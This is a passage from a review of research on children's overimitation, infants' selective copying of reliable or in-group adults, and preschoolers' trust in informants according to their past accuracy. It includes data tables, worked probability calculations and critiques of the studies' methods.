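| Chimpanzees (6) | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees (6) | Clear | 8% | 0% |
| Children (8) | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children (8) | Clear | 80% | 75% |

All six chimpanzees who started with the opaque box used the top hole less once they could see inside (p = 0.03). Those who started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole, and kept ignoring it when they moved to the opaque box. The children used it heavily with both boxes. Their median use was slightly higher on the second box in both orders, but neither change was statistically significant. They also copied details that made no difference, such as whether the experimenter lifted the door or slid it aside.

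In a pilot, children said that the game was about copying. Horner and Whiten therefore had the experimenter tell each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then leave the room during each turn. A hidden camera recorded what the child did.

It is less certain whether these children knew the step was useless. Horner and Whiten tested the chimpanzees' understanding separately, and found that they usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food over one that wouldn't, and usually avoided a rake whose path a transparent panel blocked. The children did not take these tests, so the evidence that they understood the barrier comes from other research on children of that age.

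### A mistaken belief about how the box works

The children may have thought the useless step did something. Lyons, Young and Keil propose in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007) that a child who sees an adult deliberately act on an unfamiliar object automatically treats the action as part of how the object works. On their account, she copies the useless step for the same reason she copies the useful ones.

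Lyons and colleagues first trained children aged three to five to spot useless steps. For example, an adult would stroke the side of a plastic jar with a feather, then open the jar and take out a toy. The child had to identify the step that wasn't needed. The children then watched an adult operate unfamiliar objects whose workings they could see. They still copied the useless steps, even after the adult told them to copy only the necessary ones. They also copied the useless steps under time pressure. The researchers argue that the children could not leave these steps out because they already believed the steps were part of how the objects worked.

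Their best evidence comes from another experiment. *‘Over-imitation’* (2019), a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes how five-year-olds watched an adult perform useless actions on one container before taking a reward from a second. When a bridge joined the containers, the children copied the useless actions. When a gap separated the containers, they performed those actions no more often than children who had not seen the adult do so. The experimenter had left the room and warned against doing anything "silly and extra", so the children had little social reason to copy in either condition. A belief that the first container might affect the second would explain why the bridge mattered, whereas a wish to please the experimenter would not.

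A mistaken belief also helps explain why the choice of tool matters. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copy more when the adult uses the same tool for the useless and useful steps. A child who has seen an adult fetch a toy with a stick might reasonably suspect that whatever else the adult did with the stick helped too.

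The belief that useless steps help cannot explain all overimitation, however. Ben Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds why they planned to perform a useless step. The children could explain the necessary step but often could not say why they would perform the useless one. This is only suggestive, because children may hold causal beliefs that they can't put into words. Stronger evidence is that children copy useless actions that an adult performs after getting the reward, when the actions can no longer help to get it.

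*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) tested five- to eight-year-olds with simple, familiar objects. It found that 62% copied at least one useless action, and that the rate rose with age. If confusion about causes were responsible, overimitation should have been rare and should have declined with age. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than children who hadn't. This suggests that they copied the action despite knowing it was silly, but because they rated it afterwards, some may have decided that it was silly only after trying it.

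### Doing it properly, and doing it together

Children may instead treat the useless step as part of the proper way to do something. If so, they should expect other people to include it. Kenward and, separately, Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy tested this with preschoolers by having a puppet take a turn and leave the step out. Many children objected unprompted, and some said that what the puppet did was wrong.

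According to Hoehl and colleagues, such protests can continue after the puppet gets the reward. A child who thought tapping the box made it open would expect the puppet to fail without tapping, and should have no reason to protest once it succeeded. Children also copied and protested more when the adult presented the sequence as a named activity than as a way to get the reward.

Children are less likely to follow the supposed rule when doing so causes harm. In a later experiment by Keupp's group, the useless step sometimes destroyed something valuable that belonged to the experimenter. When it did, children copied the step less and criticised the puppet less for leaving it out, although they still copied it more if the adult had presented the sequence as a convention.

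Another possibility is that children copy to get on with the demonstrator. Over (2020), in *The social function of imitation in development*, describes an experiment in which she and Malinda Carpenter showed five-year-olds videos of a group of shapes excluding another shape. These children then copied an adult more closely than children who had watched similar videos without the exclusion. The adult behaved the same way towards both groups, so the difference probably came from the children's own wish for company. However, Hoehl and colleagues point out that the score combined the choice of tool, the useful actions and a single useless one, so it mostly measured close imitation in general.

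In an experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank, a child watched two adults open a box, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. Children tended to include the useless steps only if the adult who had used them stayed. They had just seen the box open without those steps, so a mistaken belief that the steps were necessary doesn't explain this well.

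Other results are harder to explain by affiliation. Wanting an adult to like you doesn't obviously give you a reason to correct a puppet. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied antisocial and prosocial demonstrators equally at first, and favoured the prosocial one only after learning that the task had several solutions. In a 2025 study by Testa and colleagues, younger preschoolers overimitated more after a ball-tossing game that left them out, but older preschoolers overimitated more after a game that included them.

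### Copying first and asking later

Children often can't see the purpose of what adults do. A child watching someone make bread can't see what kneading accomplishes, but would get a poor loaf by skipping it. A rule of copying everything an adult does on purpose would therefore serve children well, even if it sometimes led them to copy useless steps. Andrew Whiten and colleagues proposed such a rule, later called "copy-all, refine later". To follow it, a child needs only to tell deliberate actions from accidents, without working out the reason for each step. Children can make this distinction, since they tend to leave out steps that the adult marks as mistakes.

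If copying is a default, it should appear even when nobody is teaching or watching for it. *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) found high rates of overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no direct social interaction with the stranger they copied. Affiliation is therefore an unlikely motive, although they may have assumed that the stranger knew the proper procedure.

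The second half of the rule predicts that children will drop useless steps as they learn more. Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues first showed five-year-olds the efficient way to get a reward. When a second adult then added useless steps, children performed them no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Children who had explored a box for themselves also copied fewer useless steps than children who had learned from a demonstration.

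Whether children drop useless steps, though, sometimes depends on who shows them the shorter method. Hoehl and colleagues report an experiment in which five-year-olds learned useless steps from a friendly adult and then saw a second adult get the reward from the box without them. The children switched to the shorter method if the second adult spoke to them, but kept the useless steps if she ignored them, even though they were alone and free to use any method. They saw equally good evidence in both cases that the steps were unnecessary, so they were responding to something besides that evidence.

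### One kind of reasoning, two goals

In 2018, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy proposed that overimitation needs no special explanation. On their view, children use the same reasoning whether they copy selectively or copy everything, and what they copy depends on what they think the adult's goal is. Suppose a family sings, blows out candles and cuts a cake. The singing is unnecessary if the goal is to eat cake, but leaving it out would be a mistake if the goal is to celebrate a birthday. Similarly, when an adult taps a box and then takes out a toy, a child who thinks the goal is to get the toy can ignore the tapping, while a child who thinks the adult is performing a routine should copy it.

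The proposal fits the Bayesian models of imitation well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child initially gives a 20% chance that the adult is performing a routine and an 80% chance that she just wants the toy. An adult performing the routine puts the rod into the top hole nine times in ten. If the box is clear, an adult who just wants the toy would do this only one time in ten, so seeing the action raises the probability of a routine to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the box is opaque, the top hole might be useful, so an adult who just wants the toy might use it half the time. The probability of a routine then rises only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.40), or 31%, but the child has a practical reason to copy. The child should therefore copy with both boxes, as the children in Horner and Whiten's study did.

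A learner who rarely expects routines should leave out the useless step. If the initial probability of a routine is 1%, seeing the step on the clear box raises it to only about 8%. The chimpanzees left the step out, and children under two might do the same.

Infants seem to distinguish social goals from instrumental ones. In *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts* (2025), Yasuda, Li and colleagues showed infants animated shapes, one of which copied another's movements. The infants looked longer when the imitator later approached a shape it had not imitated, which suggests that they expected it to approach the one it had. They showed no such expectation if the imitator's movement had taken it around an obstacle to touch an object. The results differed significantly between the first version (33 infants) and the second (32 infants; p = 0.038). However,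 the study measured what infants expected of others, not what they copied themselves.

This proposal could be made to fit any result. If a child copies a useless step, she must have taken the demonstration for a routine, and if she omits it, she must have taken it for a practical task. Adjusting the initial probability explains the difference between children and chimpanzees only if researchers measure that probability separately. The account also allows that a child may copy because she wants to bond with the adult, or stop because copying would do harm. Király and colleagues conceded a similar weakness in the original theory of rational imitation.

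Still, the proposal makes predictions when researchers set the apparent goal in advance. Children should copy more, and protest more at the puppet, when a sequence is presented as a named activity, and they do. The protests are especially useful because they give evidence of how a child interprets the sequence that is separate from whether she copies it. A stricter test would use a child's reaction to the puppet to predict whether she copies a different sequence by the same adult.

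Lyons's container results are harder for the proposal to explain. An action on a separate container is more plainly useless than one on a connected container, so it should be better evidence of a routine. Children should therefore copy it more, but they copied it less. The warning against silly actions doesn't explain this difference by itself, even if children took it to mean that only the reward mattered, because they heard the same warning when the containers were connected and copied anyway. The most natural explanation is that they thought the actions on connected containers might work. The proposal can include this, since a child who misunderstands a machine can still reason about goals, but then the mistaken belief explains the copying.

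### Age, culture and audience

Children overimitate more as they get older. *I wanna be like you* (2025) tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months. An adult opened each of three boxes using two useful actions and one useless one. In the main analysis, infants copied 16% of the useless actions and 89% of the useful ones, and 41% of infants copied at least one useless action. The share who copied at least one rose to 71% when the researchers also counted approximate copies and actions performed after the infant had found the toy. Infants may therefore learn more of the useless actions than the main analysis counted.

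In an earlier study, children copied useless steps at similarly low rates at 23 and 30 months (16% and 18%). The increase after 30 months resembles the difference Tecwyn and colleagues found between toddlers and preschoolers. Causal confusion alone doesn't predict this increase, because older children understand machines better. A growing awareness of conventions would predict it, but so would a better memory for long sequences.

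The 2025 study also tested the affiliation account, but infants who preferred a toy offered by a person to one offered by a robot didn't overimitate more. This is weak evidence against affiliation, because the infants as a group chose the person's toy only 51% of the time, so the task may not have measured an interest in affiliating.

Researchers have found overimitation in Western, Aboriginal Australian and southern African Bushman children, among others, although the amount varies somewhat between cultures. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied useless actions more than girls across the cultures it compared. None of the main explanations obviously predicts this sex difference. The demonstrator's presence also affects how much children overimitate across cultural groups, so a difference between two communities may partly reflect how children behave around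 an unfamiliar adult.

An audience can affect whether and how children copy, even when they are otherwise free to choose. In a study by Nicola McGuigan and a colleague, most three- and four-year-olds overimitated during the experiment but switched to an efficient method once they heard it was over. Lyons and colleagues had found that children of similar ages continued to copy in that situation. In another study, five-year-olds separated from the experimenter by a barrier performed the action above it, where she could see, even though this often made their copying less accurate. They were evidently using imitation to communicate.

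### How much copying is selective?

Rates of overimitation vary widely between tasks, and children of the same age can copy most useless steps in one procedure and almost none in another. Before about two and a half, children copy most useful steps and few useless ones. From about three, they often copy any step that an adult performs deliberately, but they are more likely to skip a step if it can't physically affect the reward, if it does harm, or if they already know a shorter method. Rates may be higher in the laboratory than in everyday life. Hoehl and colleagues point out that playful tasks with unfamiliar objects encourage children to look for rules and to show that they were paying attention.

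Most childhood copying is therefore selective in a weak sense: it varies with context. Children's responses to named activities suggest that some of it also depends on what they think an adult is trying to do. But many preschoolers copy useless steps when they are alone and after an adult has told them to leave such steps out. This is easier to explain if children have a general habit of copying deliberate actions than if they infer why the adult performed each one.

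## Do infants copy reliable people more than unreliable ones?

In the experiments described so far, the adult's circumstances or apparent purpose gave children a reason to copy an action or leave it out. An adult's track record could also give them a reason. A child who has seen a man put his shoes on his hands, for example, has less reason to copy the way he lights a lamp.

With the invented numbers for the lamp, seeing an adult with free hands use her head raised the probability that only the head works from 0.30 to 0.77. An adult who picks between hand and head at random uses her head half the time however the lamp works, so seeing her use her head would leave the probability at 0.30. An infant who reasoned this way would copy a competent adult's head touch but use a hand after watching an incompetent adult. An infant might also behave this way because they took in less of what an odd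 person did or found that person unsettling.

### Sunglasses on the foot

In *The reliability of a model influences 14-month-olds' imitation* (2010), Zmyj, Buttelmann and colleagues showed infants videos of a man using familiar objects. Half the infants saw him put sunglasses on his nose, a shoe on his foot and a glove on his hand. The other half saw him put the sunglasses on his foot, the shoe on his hand and the glove on his foot. He looked confident and said "Ah!" before each correct action, and looked unsure and said "Hm" before each wrong one.

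All the infants then saw the same test videos. In one task, the man lit a lamp with his forehead, keeping a neutral expression and resting his hands on the table. In a second task, he lit a box by sitting on it. After each video, the experimenter brought in the lamp or box and left the room.

In the first experiment, with 64 infants, those who had seen the competent man copied 52% of his unusual actions, and those who had seen the incompetent man copied 24% (p = 0.004). In a second experiment, with another 64 infants, the figures were 59% and 32% (p = 0.01). Infants who didn't copy used their hands on the lamp instead, so they had not lost interest in it.

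Infants in both conditions watched the videos more than 90% of the time, which rules out the simplest explanation based on attention, that they looked away from the incompetent man.

A more serious problem is that the man seemed uncertain whenever he was wrong. Buttelmann and Zmyj separated his uncertainty from his mistakes in 2020. *Infants’ selective imitation of a transitive agent and an intransitive agent* (Luo, Pattanakul and colleagues, 2022) reports that infants copied a competent man who seemed unsure more than an incompetent man who seemed certain, so the man's mistakes mattered more than his expression.

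Zmyj and colleagues also had the man choose one of two unfamiliar objects and caress it. Infants picked the same object about as often when he was competent as when he wasn't (57% against 55% in the first experiment, 50% against 52% in the second). The researchers argue that a general reaction to his facial expressions would have affected these choices too. This is weak evidence, because infants didn't pick even the competent man's object more often than chance, so there was little room for a bad impression of him to lower the rate.

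The order of the tasks complicates the main result:

| Experiment | Order | Copied competent man | Copied incompetent man |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lamp and box first | 38% | 34% |
| First | Lamp and box last | 67% | 15% |
| Second | Lamp and box first | 43% | 27% |
| Second | Lamp and box last | 75% | 37% |

Infants copied the competent man significantly more than the incompetent one only when the lamp and box came last. By then, they had seen the man they watched handle at least nine familiar objects, while the other infants had seen three to six. Zmyj and colleagues conclude that infants need many examples of a person's competence. However, infants in the original head-touch experiment readily copied an adult without seeing any. The extra examples also raised copying of the competent man more than they lowered copying of the incompetent one, which is odd if infants trust adults until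 they see them make mistakes. The researchers say they have no ready explanation. In the second experiment, the difference between the two orders (38 points against 16) could be due to chance.

Even if the effect is real, infants may have noticed only that the man did things wrong, not that he didn't know how to do them, as Zmyj and colleagues point out.

### Delight over an empty container

An adult can also be unreliable without misusing anything. In *Infants prefer to imitate a reliable person* (Poulin-Dubois, Brooker and Polonia, 2011), an experimenter looked into a container with evident delight, and infants then looked inside for themselves. They found a toy in the reliable condition and nothing in the unreliable one. The same experimenter then turned on a lamp with her forehead as they watched.

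Luo and colleagues tested 60 infants with a mean age of 14 months and reported copying rates of 61% for the reliable adult and 34% for the unreliable one. Those rates are consistent with 19 of 31 infants and 10 of 29, which gives p = 0.04 on Fisher's exact test. If one fewer infant had copied the reliable adult, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Ivy Brooker told Medical Xpress (2011) that infants interpret the head touch as irrational or inefficient when an unreliable adult performs it. But the adult had appeared unreliable by showing delight over an empty container, which is weak evidence about whether she understands lamps. Infants who connected the two were using a broad impression of her, which could as easily have been that she was strange as that she was badly informed.

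An adult whose emotions don't match events may seem unreliable to infants. Poulin-Dubois and Brosseau-Liard (2016), in *The Developmental Origins of Selective Social Learning*, review studies of looking time and pupil size which suggest that infants notice such mismatches by 8 months. They also describe an experiment on whether a mismatch makes infants less willing to copy in general. After an adult reacted negatively to pleasant events, 18-month-olds still copied her simple actions, such as shaking a rattle, but were less willing to rely on her emotional signals about what was in two containers. They seem to have distrusted her emotional signals without rejecting everything she did. However, shaking a rattle is a weak test of copying, since infants do it without being shown how.

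The toys are another possible explanation. Infants in the reliable condition found something to play with after the adult's signals, while those in the unreliable condition were disappointed. The first group may have enjoyed her company more and copied her for that reason. This could be tested with an adult who looked disappointed over empty containers, since she would be reliable without supplying toys. If infants copied her as often as they copied the adult with the full containers, the toys could not explain the result.

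### Following a gaze

The container task first appeared in a 2008 study of gaze-following by Chow, Poulin-Dubois and Lewis. At 14 months, infants were more likely to look where an adult was looking if she had earlier shown delight at full containers rather than empty ones. Zmyj and colleagues note that this adult showed no signs of uncertainty, so infants can respond to a record of misleading signals even when the adult doesn't appear uncertain. They also report that infants in the gaze study treated adults as reliable by default and needed repeated evidence to the contrary, the reverse of what they found in their own experiments.

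Gaze is a more natural test than the lamp, because an adult's delighted look into a container and her later glance across the room are both cues to where something interesting might be. For the same reason, passing the test may require very little understanding. An infant who has looked where this woman looks several times and found nothing could just stop following her gaze.

Younger infants can do something similar with faces on a screen. Poulin-Dubois and Brosseau-Liard describe an experiment in which one face always indicated where an animation would appear and another was right only 25% of the time. By 8 months, infants searched longer in places indicated by the accurate face. They could do this just by learning which face predicted the animation, without judging what either person knew.

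### Learning words from someone who gets them wrong

Wrong names are useful for studying reliability because the mistake is about words and need not involve emotion. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* describes an experiment by Koenig and Echols in which 16-month-olds saw pictures of familiar things such as a cat and heard true or false names for them. Infants looked longer at a person in the room who called the cat a shoe, but they did not look longer at a loudspeaker that played a false name.

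The mismatch between word and picture was the same in both cases, so the infants were responding to more than the mismatch. The result also complicates the attention account, because they looked at the mistaken person more, not less. They could still have learned less from her if watching her face kept them from looking at what she was talking about.

Other studies tested learning directly. Poulin-Dubois and Brosseau-Liard review work in which 18-month-olds were less willing to learn new words or copy a new action from an adult who had misnamed familiar objects. Two-year-olds also preferred to learn names from speakers who had been accurate. The copying result is more surprising, because someone can call a ball a shoe and still know how to work a toy. Infants may judge people to be generally competent or incompetent, but it is equally possible that any odd behaviour reduces copying.

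In *Knowing How You Know*, toddlers watched a video of a woman naming five objects, for example calling a ball a "ball" or a "dog". None of the objects whose names she used wrongly appeared later, so a child who had accepted "dog" as the word for a ball would not be confused by then seeing a dog.

In all these studies, a child who has already heard a speaker make mistakes might listen less carefully when she teaches a new word. Some researchers have therefore reversed the order. Luo and colleagues report that young children still favoured an accurate speaker's words when they learned of her accuracy only after hearing the words, which less careful listening during teaching can't explain. However, most of this evidence comes from children older than those in the lamp experiments.

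### Speaking the infant's language

Infants also copy some people less even when those people have made no mistakes. Buttelmann, Zmyj and colleagues (2013), in *Selective Imitation of In-Group Over Out-Group Members in 14-Month-Old Infants*, tested 66 infants from families that spoke only German. A man bilingual since childhood told them short stories on video, half in German and half in Russian, with each infant hearing only one language. He then silently performed the head touch and sat on the box.

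Infants copied the man on 43.9% of turns if he had spoken German and 25.8% if he had spoken Russian (p = 0.03). The difference was clearer for the head touch (46% against 21%) than for sitting on the box (42% against 30%), where it could have been chance. His competence, face and movements were the same in both conditions.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation. Infants watched the Russian stories slightly less than the German ones, but they watched the demonstrations equally closely. How long they watched the stories also didn't predict whether they copied him.

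Buttelmann and colleagues favour a social explanation, in which infants want to do things the way their own group does. They admit that it is too early to say what the infants were responding to. The infants may have found Russian unfamiliar, seen the man as unlike the people they knew, or disliked not understanding him. An infant could also infer that a foreigner is a poor guide to local customs, which would be a judgement about his knowledge rather than a wish to act like the group.

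Later attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. In 2015, Howard and colleagues found it in 19-month-olds when the demonstration was on video but not when the adult was in the room. Altınok, Király and Gergely's *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* (2022) reported a large difference with live demonstrations to Hungarian infants aged 18 to 20 months. Thirteen of 16 copied a woman who spoke Hungarian, while four of 16 copied a woman who spoke Turkish. Of 16 infants who saw no demonstration, two used their heads.

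In the Hungarian study, a different woman spoke each language, so infants may have preferred one woman for reasons other than her language. The German study avoided this problem. The infants in the Hungarian study had played with both women beforehand, so unfamiliarity with the Turkish speaker is a less likely explanation, but they may still have liked one woman more.

Infants also sometimes favour the person who probably knows less. According to Poulin-Dubois and Brosseau-Liard, 14-month-olds copied adults more than other infants when an action was new, but copied infants more when they could already do the action. They had little to learn in the second case, so they may have copied their peers to be sociable.

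### An adult who can't make up her mind

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who favours simple explanations of social learning, argues that infants in the container study learned that the adult's behaviour predicted nothing useful and then processed the adult's head touch differently. Equal looking times don't refute this, because infants could have looked for the same length of time but taken in different details.

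Luo and colleagues designed an experiment to challenge this explanation. Forty-eight infants with a mean age of 16 months watched a woman choose between toy footballs. She chose red over yellow, then yellow over green. In the transitive condition, she next chose red over green, as her earlier choices implied. In the intransitive condition, she chose green over red. Her movements were more uniform in the intransitive condition because she always reached to the same side. If infants copy people whose movements are easy to predict, they should have copied her more in that condition.

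Fewer infants copied the head touch in the intransitive condition (four of 16) than in the transitive one (ten of 16). The researchers report a one-tailed p-value of 0.037, but a two-tailed test gives 0.07.

A third condition makes the result harder to interpret. The woman's choices were consistent but came in an order that earlier research suggested infants couldn't follow. Only four of 16 infants copied her. If infants trust adults unless given a reason not to, about 60% to 70% should have done so, as is usual when an adult's hands are free. Luo and colleagues suggest that infants found her behaviour inexplicable and stopped trusting her, but this would make almost any result compatible with their account. It is also not clear that infants noticed the inconsistent choice, because they did not look at it reliably longer than at the consistent one.

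In *Infant imitation in a third-party context*, 17-month-olds watched a reliable or unreliable adult demonstrate an action to another adult. They were more willing to copy the reliable adult's action with an unfamiliar object, even though neither adult was interacting with them. Discomfort at interacting with a strange person therefore can't fully explain why infants copy unreliable adults less.

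### How secure is the effect?

The table gives the rates for the head touch alone.

| Study | Mean age in months | What differed between the adults | Copied first adult | Copied second adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zmyj and colleagues, first experiment | 14 | Used objects correctly or wrongly | 59% | 30% |
| Zmyj and colleagues, second experiment | 14 | Used objects correctly or wrongly | 61% | 36% |
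| Poulin-Dubois and colleagues | 14 | Delighted by full or empty containers | 61% | 34% |
| Luo and colleagues | 16 | Consistent or inconsistent choices | 63% | 25% |
| Buttelmann and colleagues | 14 | Spoke German or Russian | 46% | 21% |
| Altınok and colleagues | 19 | Spoke Hungarian or Turkish | 81% | 25% |

In the four comparisons, infants copied reliable people more often than unreliable ones, by 25 to 38 percentage points. But speaking a foreign language reduced copying at least as much as wearing a shoe on the hand, so a low rate of copying does not show that infants have judged someone incompetent.

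The consistency of these results is also slightly suspicious. If the true difference is about 29 percentage points, an experiment with 30 infants in each group would fail to detect it about one time in three, so the literature should contain more null results than it does. Some null results may be unpublished.

A much larger study of a different claim gives a reason to take this seriously. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who had helped another climb a hill to one who had hindered it. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), whose team included Hamlin, repeated the test in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and analysed data from 567. In the social condition, 49% of infants chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a control condition where the characters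 pushed an object instead, 56% chose the one that had pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

That study tested whether younger infants prefer helpful characters, not whether infants copy reliable people, so it is not evidence against any result in the table. But it shows that a famous finding from small groups of infants can disappear when many laboratories follow the same procedure. The reliability experiments would be fairly easy to test in the same way, because Zmyj and colleagues put their demonstrations on video and every laboratory could show infants the same man.

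## How preschoolers use an informant's past accuracy

Preschoolers can say whom they believe, so researchers don't have to infer trust from where they look or how they touch a lamp. Most experiments with preschoolers use two informants. The child first learns how accurate each one is, then hears them disagree about something she can't check.

### The two-informant task

Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) used a typical version of the task in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. The child watches a film of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in yellow. A man puts a spoon between them and asks each woman what it is called. One says it's a spoon and the other says it's a duck. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child what she thinks. After four familiar objects, the experimenter asks which woman was not very good at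 answering.

Then the experimenter brings out four objects that preschoolers can't name, such as a toilet flapper and a sprinkler attachment. For each one, he asks the child which woman she would like to ask about it. The women then give different made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", and the child says which she thinks is right. She can decide only from what she knows about the women. If she guesses, she will side with the accurate woman half the time.

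In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris used an early version of the selective trust experiment with 3- and 4-year-olds. Children who correctly identified the reliable or unreliable informant in both of two tasks then preferred the reliable one's names for new objects. This is limited evidence about preschoolers in general, because the researchers had selected the children who kept track best, and those children may also have been more attentive or better with language.

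Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, compared 3- and 4-year-olds. After one informant named three familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly, 4-year-olds asked and believed the accurate one, but 3-year-olds showed no preference. In another experiment, one informant said she didn't know what the objects were called, and both age groups preferred the informant who did.

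Koenig and Harris suggested that 3-year-olds understand ignorance before they understand false belief. But the 3-year-olds may have mixed up the two informants, which is easier to do when both give confident answers. Pasquini and colleagues made the informants easier to tell apart by keeping them in the same seats, referring to them by shirt colour and adding a fourth familiar object. The 3-year-olds in their study preferred the accurate informant, so at least some of the earlier difficulty was probably in keeping track of the informants.

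### Does one mistake count as much as several?

Outside the laboratory, people are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied how many of the four familiar objects each woman named correctly. If children trust anyone who has ever been right, they should have no preference between a woman with four correct answers and a woman with one. If they distrust anyone who has ever been wrong, they should have no preference between a woman with three correct answers and a woman with none. Children who keep count should prefer the more accurate woman in both cases.

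The first experiment tested 41 children in three pairings, and the second tested 57 other children in two pairings. The table shows how often children believed the more accurate woman about a new object.

| Correct names out of four | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (first experiment) | 50% | 80% |
| 3 against 0 (second experiment) | 55% | 69% |
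| 3 against 1 | 51% | 62% |

The 3-year-olds favoured the more accurate woman only if she had made no mistakes. When one woman had given three correct answers and the other none, the children did no better than chance, although the gap was as wide as when one had given four and the other one. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that 3-year-olds stop trusting an informant after a single error. Some of the children complained that both women had been bad at answering.

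The 4-year-olds believed the more accurate woman in every pairing, which suggests that they were tracking how often each one was wrong. In the first experiment, they could have followed two simple rules, trusting a woman who was always right and distrusting one who was always wrong. The second experiment included a pairing where neither rule helps, because one woman had been right three times and the other once. The children believed the more accurate woman 62% of the time (95% interval 53% to 72%), but when they chose whom to ask, they picked her only 53% of the time. The evidence that 4-year-olds track how often someone is wrong is therefore positive but not strong.

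The claim about 3-year-olds has weaknesses too. Their choices of whom to ask barely differed between the two pairings. They picked the more accurate woman 65% of the time when she had been right four times and the other woman once, and 61% when she had been right three times and the other woman never. When Pasquini and colleagues analysed whom children asked and whom they believed together in the first experiment, the older children did better overall, but the effect of the pairing did not differ reliably between the ages.

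In the second experiment, children rated each woman separately, and their ratings also fit poorly with a rule of distrusting anyone who makes a mistake. When one woman had been right three times and the other once, 3-year-olds called the more accurate one "good" about 70% of the time and the other about 27%. A child following that rule should have called both women bad. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their account can't explain why 3-year-olds judged this pair so well. Perhaps these children could tell who was better at naming things but didn't use that knowledge when they had to choose a name.

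### Counting errors

A calculation shows what a child who keeps count should conclude. Suppose she gives every new adult the benefit of the doubt, as if she had already heard nine correct names and one wrong one from her. After three more correct names and one more mistake, the adult has been right 12 times out of 14. If two informants have accuracy rates p and q, and exactly one of them is right about a new object, the probability that it is the first is

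p × (1 − q) / [p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)]

With three correct names against none, p is 12/14, q is 9/14 and the formula gives 77%. It gives 88% for four against none, 84% for four against one and 71% for three against one. A child who chose names in proportion to these probabilities would behave much like the 4-year-olds. The starting numbers are invented, though, and others would fit less well.

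The calculation also gives an informant with a perfect record an advantage. Choosing between informants with four correct answers and one is easier than choosing between informants with three and none, although the difference is three in both cases. So the 3-year-olds' preference for a flawless informant needn't come from a separate rule. They could be doing a noisier version of what 4-year-olds do, in which only the clearest contrasts affect their choices.

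A child who just subtracts one woman's errors from the other's would also find four against none easiest and three against one hardest. Pasquini and colleagues propose a way to tell these strategies apart. Ann names four objects and gets all four right, Beth names eight and gets four right, and Carol names four and gets none right. Children who track proportions should prefer Ann to Beth and Beth to Carol. Children who count only errors should have no preference between Beth and Carol, who each made four, and children who count only correct answers should have none between Ann and Beth, who each gave four.

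The results also do not show whether children came to trust the accurate woman, distrust the inaccurate one, or both. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009) point out that children choosing between a very accurate informant and a very inaccurate one would make the same choice in all three cases. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would have to pair each woman with someone who had given no names.

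Children might also think an informant who calls a spoon a duck is joking or lying. Pasquini and colleagues consider a joke unlikely, because in follow-up work by Corriveau and Harris, 3- and 4-year-olds still preferred the accurate informant a week later. Preferring the accurate informant's names for objects doesn't show whether children think she knows more.

Inattention is a less likely explanation, because Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020) found that after a speaker proved inaccurate, preschoolers also discounted what she had told them earlier.

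### When a familiar teacher gets things wrong

Outside the laboratory, children usually learn from people they know. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested whether a few errors would outweigh that familiarity. They filmed two teachers from different sites of the same preschool, so each teacher was familiar to one group of children and a stranger to the other. This ruled out a general preference for one woman's looks or manner. For the 5-year-olds, they did the same with two kindergarten teachers at another school.

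Children of all three ages at first preferred their own teacher to another teacher when the two gave different names or uses for new objects. They then saw one teacher name four familiar objects correctly while the other named all four incorrectly. The table shows how often they believed their own teacher before and after this.

| Age | Own teacher right: before | After | Own teacher wrong: before | After |
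|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (20 children) | 64% | 61% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 (21 children) | 63% | 93% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 (20 children) | 71% | 88% | 79% | 15% |

The informant's past accuracy made no reliable difference to the 3-year-olds' trust. The 4-year-olds trusted her more after she had been right, but their drop in trust after she had been wrong was not statistically significant. The 5-year-olds' trust fell sharply after she had been wrong. Each figure comes from only 10 or 11 children, and the 5-year-olds came from a different city, so the exact ages at which these changes occur are uncertain.

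The younger children may have misremembered what happened. Among 3-year-olds whose own teacher had made the mistakes, 67% of answers about who had been good at naming were correct just after the film, but only 27% were correct after four more objects. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the children's memories had shifted towards what they expected of their teacher.

A child who has heard her teacher use hundreds of words correctly has good grounds for ignoring four mistakes, so the 5-year-olds were not necessarily the better reasoners. But a teacher who normally names 99 objects in 100 correctly would get four in a row wrong only about once in 100 million tries. A child would more sensibly conclude that the teacher wasn't trying to answer correctly. When the researchers asked why she had made a mistake and offered two explanations, half of the 5-year-olds said she was "just pretending". Children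 who believed this had good reason to doubt the next name she gave, even if they thought she knew the right one.

### Adults, accents and majorities

Age is another reasonable guide to who knows what things are called. In *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, Jaswal and Neely (2006) found that preschoolers normally preferred an adult's names for new objects to a child's. But they preferred the child's names if the child had been right about familiar objects and the adult had been wrong, so they evidently don't just defer to whoever has more authority.

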